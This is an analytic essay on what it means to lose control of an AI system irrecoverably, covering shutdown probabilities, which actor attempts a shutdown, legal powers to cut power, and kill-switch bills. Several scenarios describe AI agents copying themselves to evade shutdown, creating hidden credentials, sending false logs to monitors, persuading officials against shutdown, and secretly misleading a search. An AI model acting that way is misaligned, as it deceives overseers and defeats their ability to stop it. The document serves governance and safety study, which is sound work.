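"Dial the right combination" therefore doesn't count as a plan for opening the safe, so the actor can only guess or search. A single guess has a one-in-a-million chance of success. At ten seconds a try, the actor can test 60,480 combinations in a week, which makes q about 0.06, and all of them in 116 days. If the safe locks permanently after three wrong tries, q is three in a million, however long the actor has.

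### A plan that exists and a plan someone can find

Logicians have made this distinction exact. Alternating-time temporal logic is a formal language for stating what an agent or group can bring about whatever everyone else does. A strategy, in its simplest form, is a rule that assigns an action to every state of the world. If the agent has perfect information, the rule may assign a different action to each state. For imperfect information, *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) adds a condition:

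if w ~ w′, then s(w) = s(w′)

Here s is the strategy, and w ~ w′ means the agent can't tell state w from state w′. The agent must do the same thing in states it can't tell apart.

Suppose the last copy of a rogue agent is at one of two sites, and the actor doesn't know which but has time to cut the power at only one. The strategy "cut the power wherever the copy is" would work in both states, but it breaks the condition that the actor must do the same thing in states they can't tell apart. "Cut site 1" and "cut site 2" meet the condition, but each works in only one state. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) describes ability under perfect information as what a group might achieve "if allowed to make lucky guesses along the way". Ability under imperfect information requires the group to identify a strategy as well as execute it.

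Under a weaker standard, which logicians call objective ability, a strategy must satisfy the condition but only has to work from the actual state. Subjective ability requires it to work from every state the actor considers possible.

| Standard | What must exist | Verdict if the copy is in fact at site 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | A strategy that works, even if it uses facts the actor lacks | Able |
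| Imperfect information, objective | A strategy that satisfies the condition and works from the actual state | Able, because "cut site 1" works |
| Imperfect information, subjective | A strategy that satisfies the condition and works from every state the actor considers possible | Unable |
| Success probability, with the sites equally likely | A plan that the actor has reason to choose | q = 0.5 |

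Objective ability is too broad for a shutdown test because it counts a lucky guess as ability. Subjective ability is too narrow because it treats an actor who is 99% sure that the copy is at site 1 as unable. Using q avoids both problems, because it gives 0.5 for the guess and 0.99 for the actor who is almost sure.

Knowing that a winning strategy exists isn't enough either. *Together We Know How to Achieve* (Naumov and Tao, 2017) describes a traveller at a fork where a sign says that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death. The traveller knows that one of the roads is the right choice, but not which. *Strategic Coalitions with Perfect Recall* (2017) traces the point to a 2004 paper by Wojciech Jamroga and Wiebe van der Hoek, who distinguished knowing that one has a suitable strategy from knowing the strategy itself. A government is in the same position if it knows that an agent's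 copies are all in one building in its capital, but not which building.

The actor may be able to find the copies. *Distributed Knowing How* (2025) includes a proof that if a group knows how to reach a position in which it will know how to do something, it already knows how to do it. An actor that can reliably find the copies, and could shut them down once it found them, therefore already knows how to shut them down.

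Groups complicate the question because their members know different things. Naumov and Tao work with distributed knowledge, which is roughly what the members would know if they pooled their information. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals* (2020) also considers stricter standards, such as requiring everyone on the team to know that the strategy wins. For example, a cloud provider might know which customer rents each server, while the developer knows what the agent's traffic looks like, so they could find the agent only by combining what they know. Companies need time and permission to share such information, so it is safer to count the sharing as a step in the plan than to assume it has already happened.

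### Feasibility in politics

Political philosophers face much the same problem when they ask which policies are feasible. In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, Brennan and Southwood (2007) define feasibility as a reasonable probability of success conditional on trying, and apply this to governments and companies as well as individuals. Their definition is very close to requiring q to reach the threshold θ, with "reasonable" in place of a number. They reject defining feasibility as logical possibility, because it is logically possible for someone with no medical training to perform successful brain surgery. They also reject defining it as likelihood, because a lazy father could easily go to his daughter's hockey game even though he will almost certainly stay in bed and miss it.

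Wiens (2012), in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, objects that the "would succeed if they tried" test ignores whatever stops people from trying. People often call a policy infeasible because nobody with the power to adopt it wants to. He cites an economist's remark that closing loopholes in the US tax code would be more politically feasible than raising taxes on millionaires. Assuming that politicians try to raise those taxes leaves out the main obstacle, their unwillingness to try.

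Wiens proposes treating motivation as a resource, like money, technology and institutions. A goal is infeasible if people couldn't attain any stock of resources that would let them reach it. For a goal to be feasible, they must also be able to meet all its requirements together. With $100, someone can buy twenty items at $5 or ten at $10, but not both. A government might have enough political support to seize a foreign company's servers, or to black out a city for a day, but not enough for a shutdown that required both.

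This account has problems too. Southwood points out in *The feasibility issue*, a survey of the debate, that Wiens explains motivational resources partly by people's capacity to be motivated, which raises many of the same puzzles as feasibility itself. If feasibility required only attainable resources, it would be feasible for someone to win ten lotteries in a day.

Southwood accepts that his own earlier definition has trouble with people who can't bring themselves to try. He imagines that the Olympic swimmer Michael Phelps has a phobia of jellyfish and can't try to rescue someone from water that contains harmless ones. Under the definition, the rescue is still feasible. Many people find that result wrong, although some philosophers accept it. Southwood and Gilabert (2016) argue that one way of explaining such cases away either fails or exposes the conditional analysis to new counterexamples.

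### When nobody would try

There is still a good reason to leave motivation out of the definition. Holly Lawford-Smith, whom Wiens quotes, leaves it out because she doesn't want to let people "off the moral hook". If unwillingness made a shutdown infeasible, a company could escape its duty to shut a system down by refusing. Wiens replies that Lawford-Smith decides what feasibility is for before working out what it is. That is a fair criticism of an account of the word's ordinary meaning, but people writing a technical definition may design it for a purpose, as long as they report what it leaves out.

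The political philosopher Brian Carey (2025) argues in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* for using more than one notion of feasibility. To decide whether someone deserves blame for not acting, we should ask how likely they were to succeed if they tried. To predict what will happen, we also need the probability that they will try. He imagines activists who want to abolish capital punishment and know that voters care more about its cost than about human dignity. The activists should plan around this, even if they blame the voters for it.

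A shutdown assessment could follow this advice by also reporting r, the probability that the actor would attempt a shutdown if the situation called for one. If nobody else acts, the chance of a successful shutdown is at most r × q, and it may be lower because q assumes the best available plan. Suppose one system has a q of 0.95 and an r of 0.02, while another has a q of 0.02 and an r of 0.95. The chance is at most 1.9% in both cases, but the first system needs clearer authority or rules agreed in advance about when to act, while the second needs better means of shutting it down. Reporting only q would make the first system look safe, and reporting only the product would hide what needs fixing.

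The reason for a low r matters as well. Ministers may fear the political cost, or their coalition may be split over issues unrelated to AI. It is more worrying if the system itself has talked them out of acting, as in the payment network case. There is a strong argument for calling that a loss of control, because the system has prevented a shutdown as effectively as cutting a cable would. Even so, it's better to record this under r than to lower q, because a shutdown order would still work if the ministers changed their minds or lost an election to people who disagreed with them. A new government would not have that option if the system had disabled every means of stopping it.

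## Who is imagined to be making the attempt?

If the ministers can't bring themselves to switch off the payment network, engineers at the company that built the system could still try, and so could a neighbouring country that hosts some of its servers. Their chances of success would differ, so calling the loss irrecoverable means little until we know whose attempt would fail.

### From one company to everyone alive

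The developer is the natural first candidate because it knows the system best and usually has some kind of stop command. If its attempt would fail, that is a useful early warning but a poor reason to call the loss irrecoverable, because a developer can't enter other people's buildings and unplug their machines.

The firm running the system is often a different company, and it may have more power than the developer or less. Suppose a hospital downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a computer in its basement. The hospital can pull the plug, while the developer may not even know that the hospital exists. If the hospital instead rents access to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can stop the model for everybody and the hospital can only close its own account. Firms also lose track of what they run. *Who Can Say No?* cites a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered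 unapproved agents at work, and only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old ones. (A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so the figures are rough.)

A government can give orders to companies and seize machines, but mostly within its own borders. The case for a coalition is that the hardware is spread across countries. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers who would have to join a pause in AI development. If American companies had a long enough lead, a US pause might be enough for a while. Otherwise, China would have to pause too.

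The widest candidate is all of humanity. If everyone alive would fail together, nobody can object that the definition overlooked somebody stronger.

Suppose an agent runs at its developer's own site, at a cloud provider in the same country, and at a data centre in a friendly foreign country. The table gives each actor an invented chance of stopping it at each site. An attempt succeeds only if it stops the agent at all three sites, and the chances are assumed to be independent.

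| Actor | Developer's site | Cloud provider | Foreign data centre | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Home government | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| Both governments | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| All of humanity | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

At θ = 0.5, the developer has irrecoverably lost control of the agent, but the developer's government has not. At θ = 0.9, only humanity as a whole could still regain control of the agent.

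A group should never do worse than one of its members, since it can always let that member act alone. But a government doesn't automatically include the developer. If the two have fallen out, the government may lack the engineers who know what the agent's traffic looks like, and its q could be lower than the developer's.

### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger chose the widest actor. They call an AI system prepotent if its deployment would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, in a way that meets two conditions:

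- **Impact:** the transformation would be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- **Unstoppability:** no group of humans existing at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, "even if every human in the collective were suddenly in unanimous agreement" that they should.

Changing the nature of the transformation doesn't count as stopping it, so people might still be able to steer a prepotent system's effects. A system can also become prepotent after its release.

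The impact condition on its own roughly defines what others call transformative AI. Because of this condition, a system that only sent spam would not be prepotent, even if it were irrecoverable because all of humanity acting together could not switch it off. A system could also be prepotent without being irrecoverable, because the unstoppability condition is about stopping the transformation, whereas a shutdown attempt is about stopping the system. If people stopped every copy, but chemicals it had already released kept altering the atmosphere, the shutdown would have succeeded and the system could still have been prepotent.

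Critch and Krueger describe three capabilities that might make a system prepotent. The first is technological autonomy, the ability to outperform the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals. A system with this ability might expand as human industry has, and people might be as unable to resist it as other animals have been to resist us. The second is fast replication. A virus can kill a much more intelligent host because it only has to get past the immune system. Similarly, an AI system that copied itself and consumed resources quickly enough might be prepotent without general intelligence. The third is social skill, which a system could use to persuade nations to give up control of their resources.

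The assumption of sudden unanimity removes most of what makes international action difficult. Nobody has to win an election, no company holds out, and no government tries to profit while its rivals shut down. Because the agreement is sudden, nobody spends months on persuasion. The assumption makes sense if the aim is to describe the limits of human power, but it also makes the test very hard for humanity to fail.

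Suppose an agent runs on ten million home computers. No coalition of governments could search them all, but the owners could wipe their machines if they all agreed to stop it. If each owner had a one-in-a-million chance of missing the copy, about ten copies would survive on average, and the chance of removing every copy in the first round would be about 1 in 22,000. But a second round against ten remaining copies would work 99.999% of the time if they hadn't spread again.

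Assuming unanimity also fits badly with the third capability. A system that held power only by persuading people would lose it if everyone agreed to stop it. It could be prepotent only if people had already handed over something they couldn't take back, such as control of weapons or factories. Without that, even a system that could keep humanity divided forever would count as stoppable.

### The point of no return

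The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a much smaller group making the attempt. His blog post *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* defines the point of no return as the day when "we AI risk reducers" lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. He was writing partly about careers, since a plan that takes ten years to produce results is no use to someone who will lose their influence in five.

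He gives three examples of how that day could come before any AI system holds political power:

- A superhuman agent is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, meaning how to give it goals that suit people. Others will soon build their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger.
- Weaker systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown.
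- AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously, even though AI isn't very capable at anything else.

In all three cases, humanity could probably still switch the machines off if everyone suddenly agreed to do so. Critch and Krueger's test assumes this agreement, but people trying to reduce AI risk have only modest influence, and they fail if others won't listen. The point of no return can therefore come years before any system is prepotent.

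Kokotajlo's date is the right one for somebody deciding what to work on this year. It would make a poor definition of irrecoverable loss of control, because it could date the loss to the day some researchers lost a political argument, even though a later government might change its mind and shut everything down within a week. In the second and third examples, the obstacle is a low r rather than a low q, because nobody with power would make the attempt.

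He also accepts that influence may fade over several years and may already be fading. Even if the threshold were sharp, each actor would cross it on a different date. The agent that began copying itself on 1 March had by 10 March spread too widely for any realistic effort to stop it. The developer might have lost the ability to stop it on 1 March, and the developer's government on 5 March, when the first copies reached a country that refuses to cooperate.

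### Why billions of people can't simply try

It is hard to say what "humanity tries to shut the system down" would involve. In *Feasibility*, the political philosopher Stemplowska (2016) gives the example of everyone in the world who can touch their nose doing so next Tuesday. If they all tried, they would almost certainly succeed, so this is highly feasible under the conditional test that Brennan and Southwood favour. It is also more feasible under that test than a football team carrying out a plan to score, which takes skill and luck.

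This is plainly wrong, in her view, because the world's population has no way to make or coordinate a collective decision. Most people would never hear that Tuesday was the day. She also imagines two people in separate rooms who can't communicate. Each has 1,000 numbered buttons, and they can save a life only by pressing the same number. Both are willing and each can press any button, but if they choose at random, their chance of saving the life is one in a thousand.

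A shutdown that requires people to cut the power at forty sites in the same minute is closer to the buttons example than to the home computers example. Even if everyone suddenly agreed to shut the system down, they still wouldn't know which site to go to or when.

Stemplowska proposes a "constrained account" instead. A collective action is feasible if it meets two conditions:

- **Incentives:** there is a set of incentives, one for each person involved, that would make them all likely to do their parts successfully.
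- **Knowledge:** they don't depend on the offer of those incentives to learn how to carry out the action, or that they have a part to play.

She allows imaginary incentives, such as eternal beauty or immortality, so unwillingness alone never makes an action infeasible. A cloud provider that would switch off its servers for a trillion dollars is able to switch them off. Someone who has been awake for days may be unable to stay awake, because eventually no reward could keep them trying. Her later article, *The incentives account of feasibility* (2020), defends a simplified version against the philosopher David Estlund, whose conditional account she considers too permissive.

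She adds an exception for conscience. An action is still feasible for people who would refuse every incentive to take it only because they think it is wrong. The payment-network ministers would therefore count as able to order a shutdown, even though the AI system has convinced them that it would be monstrous. She argues that phobias limit what people can do, whereas moral beliefs express who they are. That is a good reason in ordinary cases, but it is less convincing if the beliefs came from the system that people need to switch off.

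The knowledge condition is more useful for a shutdown test. Stemplowska applies it to a case of Estlund's in which one surgeon must cut and another must stitch, and cutting alone would make the patient's death more painful. She concludes that saving the patient isn't feasible for them if they can't communicate and neither has reason to expect the other to turn up. Two governments that each host half of an agent's copies could be in the same position. If only one cuts the power, it damages its own economy and the agent keeps running. A hotline between them could greatly raise their joint q without giving either any new power over machines. A definition for groups can therefore assume that the members are willing, but it should count the work of telling them what to do as part of the plan.

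### What the actor knows and who helps

When we imagine someone trying to stop an AI system, we also imagine that they have some information, because nobody tries to stop a system without a reason. *Who Can Say No?* recounts that in May 2026 OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from agents under test, but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Perhaps the company could have stopped the agents in June if somebody had told it about the problem.

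It is probably best to assume that the hypothetical actor is told only that this system must be stopped, not what it has done or where its copies are. The chance of noticing the problem in time is then part of r, the chance that an attempt happens.

The actor must find the copies itself, and some actors are better placed to do so than others. Governments can detect large collections of AI chips fairly easily, but Barnett and Scher ask how many chips nobody could quickly locate and monitor. Some may be kept alongside ordinary computers or inside military sites. A coalition that already shared a register of chips would start out knowing much more about where to look than one that had to compile a register during the emergency.

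Help from other AI systems is harder to deal with, because the actor may not have a trustworthy AI assistant to search for copies. In Kokotajlo's first example, people can oppose an unaligned system only with an unaligned system of their own.

Suppose a government has a 0.4 chance of finding every copy unaided. An AI assistant would raise this to 0.8 if it were reliable, but lower it to 0.1 if it were secretly misleading the search. If there is a 10% risk that the assistant is misleading the search, the chance of success with its help is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.73. The government does better without the assistant once that risk exceeds about 57%. A definition that assumed a reliable assistant would put the chance of success at 0.8 whatever the real risk.

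### An off switch built in advance

Some shutdown capacity takes so long to build that an actor must have it before the emergency starts. Barnett and Scher propose an "Off Switch" that would give a legitimate authority the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, for decades if necessary. The authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. Most of the proposal concerns the whole industry, but it also covers shutting down a single system that has escaped from its developer.

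Barnett and Scher think the current course of AI development will probably end in catastrophe, and they want governments to use the switch. But they argue that people who disagree should still want the option. That seems right, although a switch able to stop AI development everywhere would be a powerful tool in the wrong hands. They ask how to protect it from illegitimate power grabs and from a misaligned AI system that might use it to shut down competitors.

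Nobody has a detailed design for an off switch yet. The agenda's roughly 400 research questions include whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so, which parts of a switch would need long preparation, and how widely AI could spread before no switch would work. The agenda suggests that a first version might operate only inside the United States.

An off switch that the actor doesn't have yet counts only if the plan includes building it, as with any other resource. Suppose a coalition has a 0.2 chance of stopping some system today and would have a 0.9 chance with an off switch. Building one takes a year and has a 0.6 chance of succeeding. If the coalition has two years, q is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62, as long as the system doesn't become harder to stop in the meantime. If it has only a month, q is still 0.2.

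### Someone in a position to say no

*Who Can Say No?* distinguishes technical control from institutional control, and each is of little use without the other. For example, an actor can have a working off switch but nobody in a position to press it. The paper argues that the abilities to build AI, to check it and to stop it are now held by different groups. Companies build the systems and decide when to release them. Independent evaluators can examine a system and publish a warning, but they can't stop anything. Governments can regulate, but only within their own borders.

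The paper's banking example shows that formal authority isn't enough either. The Swiss financial regulator had broad authority over Credit Suisse and raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

It matters whether "the developer" means the company or the engineer on duty. The engineer may be able to stop every server in minutes but need permission from an executive who is asleep. If the engineer is the actor, the attempt includes getting that permission, which takes time and may be refused. Treating the company as the actor assumes that the executive is already determined to act. A description of the actor should therefore include both who gives the order and who carries it out. With a published open-weight model, nobody at the developer can give an order that reaches every copy, so the authority has to come from the firms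 running the model or from governments.

### A separate figure for each actor

One option is to report a separate q for each actor rather than look for the right one. *The Concept of Feasibility* offers some philosophical support for this, arguing that "feasible" has no single correct sense and that a sensible reply to "is it feasible?" is to ask which facts we are holding fixed. For example, a small party that wants participatory democracy may have no chance of getting it through the present parliament. That is a good reason for the party not to spend time on parliamentary deals, but trying to change public opinion may still be worthwhile.

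Different people likewise have different uses for the figures in the table, and a single figure for "humans" would not help a developer or a government decide whom to call. A developer with a q of 0.02 should call its government immediately. The government, with a q of 0.56, has good reason to call its ally before acting alone, since together they would have a q of 0.85.

Reporting several figures means making more estimates from little evidence, and people may quote whichever figure suits them. The figure for humanity is the easiest to misuse, because it will be high for almost any system that exists today, and a company could quote it to make a dangerous product sound safe.

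If regulators need a single verdict, they should probably base it on the largest group that already has a way to decide and act together in the time available. That might be one government or a few close allies for an attempt lasting a week, or a much larger coalition for one lasting several years. Humanity in sudden agreement is still useful as an upper limit, since a system that could defeat all of humanity could also defeat any smaller group.

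The separate figures don't combine easily, however, because different actors may fail for the same reason. Suppose a government and a coalition each have a 0.5 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 0.75 if their failures are independent, but still 0.5 if both would fail only when there is a hidden server that neither can find.

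## Must the attempt be lawful?

A government can know which building a dangerous agent is running in and still have no legal power to switch it off. Whether that government is "able" to shut the agent down depends on whether the definition counts only lawful means, a restriction that people could interpret in three different ways.

The strictest reading allows the actor only the legal powers it already holds. The best argument for it is that officials can rely on these powers. If a federal official asks a utility to cut off one of its largest customers, the utility's lawyers will want to know which law allows it. Under the strict reading, the answer also doesn't depend on whether officials are timid or reckless, and a government can't improve its score by planning to break the law.

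A looser reading adds any power that a legislature could grant in time. Legislatures can act quickly in a crisis. On 9 March 1933, the US Congress took up and passed an emergency banking law, and President Roosevelt signed it the same day. If a shutdown attempt may last a year, it would be odd to assume that the law won't change during it. Getting a new law is then a step in the plan, with its own delay and chance of failure, like getting any other resource the actor lacks.

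The loosest reading allows anything officials would do in an emergency, lawful or not. It is appealing because of the word "irrecoverable": if soldiers could unplug a system within an hour, it is strange to say that control is gone for good because they have no warrant. Officials sometimes act first and settle their legal authority later. In 1933, Roosevelt relied on a doubtful reading of a wartime trade act to close the country's banks, and Congress approved the closure in a law passed three days later.

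Each reading allows everything the stricter ones allow, so q cannot fall as the reading loosens. How much it rises depends on what existing law permits, which in the United States seems to be rather little.

### Cutting the power under existing law

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked whether US authorities could stop an out-of-control AI system by cutting off its electricity. They found that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) describes the problem as mainly legal. Power grid rules don't provide for disconnecting an industrial site immediately, or for a computing facility that harms people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the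 system might have copied itself elsewhere by then.

Grid operators can order utilities to cut power to customers as a last resort when demand threatens to exceed supply, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026), but the purpose of that authority is to keep the grid in balance. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that residents could run air conditioning (Hale, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, 2026). Switching to generators frees up grid electricity but leaves the servers running.

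Colgan and colleagues treat a power cut as the last of six steps, since it is the costliest and the least precise:

| Step | Who controls it | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer and the firm deploying it | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches carefully enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from the network or revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer and cloud provider | It holds accounts that no human knows about |
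| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force others to disconnect it from the network | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the data centre's landlord | Officials must reach many private firms, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
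| 6. Cut off grid electricity | Utility, grid operator and government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

The sixth step matters only if the earlier ones fail, which the paper says could happen in four ways. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to because the system is acting autonomously. The system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may not agree quickly enough that control has been lost. A capable system could bring about all four by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge, so it would be a mistake to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent.

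### A rented agent

The paper's main scenario involves a moderately capable system. A mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a leading closed model for private use and fine-tunes them (trains the model further) for commercial cyber operations. It runs the resulting agent on leased machines in a colocation data centre, where many firms rent space. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the fine-tuned agent or its hardware, so the third step fails.

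Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account. Nobody then has a complete list of what it can reach, and the second step fails too. The agent extracts payments it calls consulting fees, and adapts faster than the people trying to keep it out. Meanwhile, it sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

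The data centre's operator could still unplug the machines, but it would be cutting off a paying customer whose records look normal. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if private firms won't act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts, and that cutting grid power is "at best a weak backstop".

They identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including trouble locating the agent, backup power on the site, and several kinds of legal and institutional uncertainty. The agent is hard to locate partly because the sites that could run a model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. A clearer law would not solve the problems of location or backup power.

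Colgan and colleagues consider only US domestic authority, leaving out international coordination, controls built into the model, and the security of the grid in general. They also assume an agent that can't quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. They accept that some agents seem able to move to almost any device, and that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than officials can detect it and issue an order. They deliberately chose a moderate level of danger, because people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. Their finding therefore gives a low q on the strictest reading, for one method of shutdown in one country. It doesn't show how high q would be if officials ignored the law.

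### Data centres without the grid

Even if a judge grants the order and the utility obeys at once, the agent may be unaffected. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and on-site backup power kept them running.

Backup systems are designed to do this. According to The Wall Street Journal, data centres have equipment that monitors the grid for disturbances, and many automatically disconnect from the grid and switch to backup supplies when one occurs. Quartz (2026) describes an incident in Fairfax County, Virginia, in which the local data centres all switched to backup generators at the same time. The sudden loss of demand forced the grid operator, PJM, and the local utility to scramble to prevent widespread blackouts.

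In Fortune's *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm* (2026), US Energy Secretary Chris Wright says that industrial diesel generators at such facilities could produce 35 gigawatts, enough for many millions of homes.

An order addressed only to the utility is therefore not enough. If a data centre has enough generator fuel for two days, cutting its grid connection won't shut it down within one day. If the attempt can take a week, the cut works only if somebody also stops the fuel deliveries. Sending someone into the building to turn off the generators is quicker, but permission to disconnect a customer from the grid doesn't include permission to enter the customer's premises. Each extra action may need its own legal basis and adds another way for the plan to fail.

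### Who holds the controls

Electricity is only one place to intervene. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and colleagues, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes possible switches at several levels, from chips and buildings to software and communications. At each level, one or more "intervention owners" have technical control of the switch and can carry out an order to use it. An intervention owner may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system.

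Every level also offers narrow and broad options. A network company can block one internet address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer may only need to close an account or restrict access. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and more coordination between the people who control those measures.

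CSET compares these switches to the emergency shutdown systems in refineries and chemical plants, which stop a process when conditions become dangerous. The comparison is more helpful for understanding how the switches work than who has the authority to use them. A refinery's operator normally controls both the dangerous process and the means of stopping it. With a rented AI agent, different companies may control the agent and the means of stopping it, with none of them understanding the whole situation.

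Feldgoise and colleagues list what someone issuing an order would need to know: where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. A statute can settle in advance who may give the order, but not where the agent is, and it is of little use if the person ordered to act doesn't control a switch that would work. This is another case of the gap between institutional and technical control, in which the authority may exist but be directed at the wrong company.

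A strict reading restricts governments much more than the owners of the machines. A company generally needs no new law to turn off its own servers. Companies are also trying to make this faster. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), they are experimenting with layers of defences that stop agents and shut down the resources they depend on. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". If these work, OpenAI could lawfully stop an agent on its own servers much faster than a government could get a court order, but they wouldn't help with the rented agent.

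### The AI Kill Switch Act

Several proposals would give governments more power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, bears most clearly on a shutdown attempt. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, as Lieu's office announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

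The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, order a company to stop running an AI system, cut off some or all of its users, or shut it down. The order must be proportionate to the incident. It could apply only to a company that runs the system or a product that includes it, offers it to others through something like a hosted service, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop.

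Read literally, the revenue test might exclude a new model in its first year on sale, since it earned nothing the year before. But "technology" could also mean a company's AI products as a group, in which case a large developer would qualify immediately. The department could probably fix this problem, since it would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the law's passage and every year after that.

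The Secretary may act after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. This means any of four things:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
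- It enters a "loss-of-control scenario", which means that it pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

Only the third definition requires serious harm, so officials could act fairly early. The fourth uses "loss of control" in an unusual sense, because it concerns what the system is pursuing, whether or not people could still stop it. It might include an agent that anyone could unplug and exclude one that nobody could stop, if that agent was doing what its operator wanted.

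A company that receives an order must obey as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance, for example through an audit or inspection. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking doesn't suspend the order. It can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

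For a large developer running its own model on its own servers, this would be a real improvement on going to court first. It would help much less with Brown's rented agent. The mid-sized firm running the agent probably earns too little to qualify. The developer of the original model may qualify, but it has no control over the fine-tuned version. The data centre's operator could unplug the agent, but renting out space isn't clearly the same as operating an AI system. The Secretary might therefore have no power over the only company able to help.

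The bill has a similar gap for models whose weights anyone can download. According to an article on his office's website, Rep. Ted Lieu thinks the bill as written would not affect these open-weight models.

Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. This criticism is only partly fair to Lieu's bill, which also requires companies to maintain the technical means to shut down their systems. But those means are mostly the developer's own controls, the third step in the Brown paper's list. The bill does not cover internet carriers, landlords or backup generators.

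### Whose switch, and when?

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object to the current enthusiasm for kill switches because it is dangerously unclear who would pull the trigger, what would go off, and when this would be justified.

The AI Kill Switch Act is clear about who acts, since the Secretary gives the order and the company carries it out. It is less clear about what must be shut down. The bill allows the Secretary to order a company to "shut down such technology", but does not specify whether that means one version of a model, every version, or also the agents that customers have built on top of it. A company could follow one interpretation of the order and leave the dangerous copies running.

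The third objection is the strongest. An AI system that pursues an unintended goal could be doing anything from draining a city's bank accounts to reorganising somebody's email. The proportionality requirement should rule out the most absurd orders. But the same official decides both whether an incident has occurred and what response is proportionate, and a court may review the decision only afterwards.

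It is also unclear whether the bill covers an agent that escapes during a test. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. OpenAI's agents were being tested when they broke into Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which suggests that the exemption ends once an agent gets out. But it does not define "structured testing", so in an emergency a company's lawyers could argue that the test was still running.

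Some critics object to any mandatory switch. The opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), in the Washington Examiner, attacks the bill as a response to science fiction. A mandatory switch does create something new for a hostile person or AI system to misuse, much as hidden text in a file could trick Gemini into stopping its work. This risk is a good reason to protect the switch carefully, but a weaker reason to have no switch, because a company without one would have to improvise during an attack.

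### Powers that a legislature could grant in time

Besides Lieu's bill, Feldgoise and colleagues list three other recent kill-switch proposals: S. 5417 in the US Senate, a House bill from Representative Tom Kean, and an executive order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued on 18 September. Newsom's order is meant to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch, but it doesn't yet give anyone a switch to use.

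The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members introduced on 9 September, is meant to help businesses and federal agencies find and stop dangerous agents inside their own networks, according to Gottheimer's office in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). It could have helped the organisations that Brown's imaginary agent broke into, but it would have been less useful for stopping the agent itself, which was running in somebody else's building.

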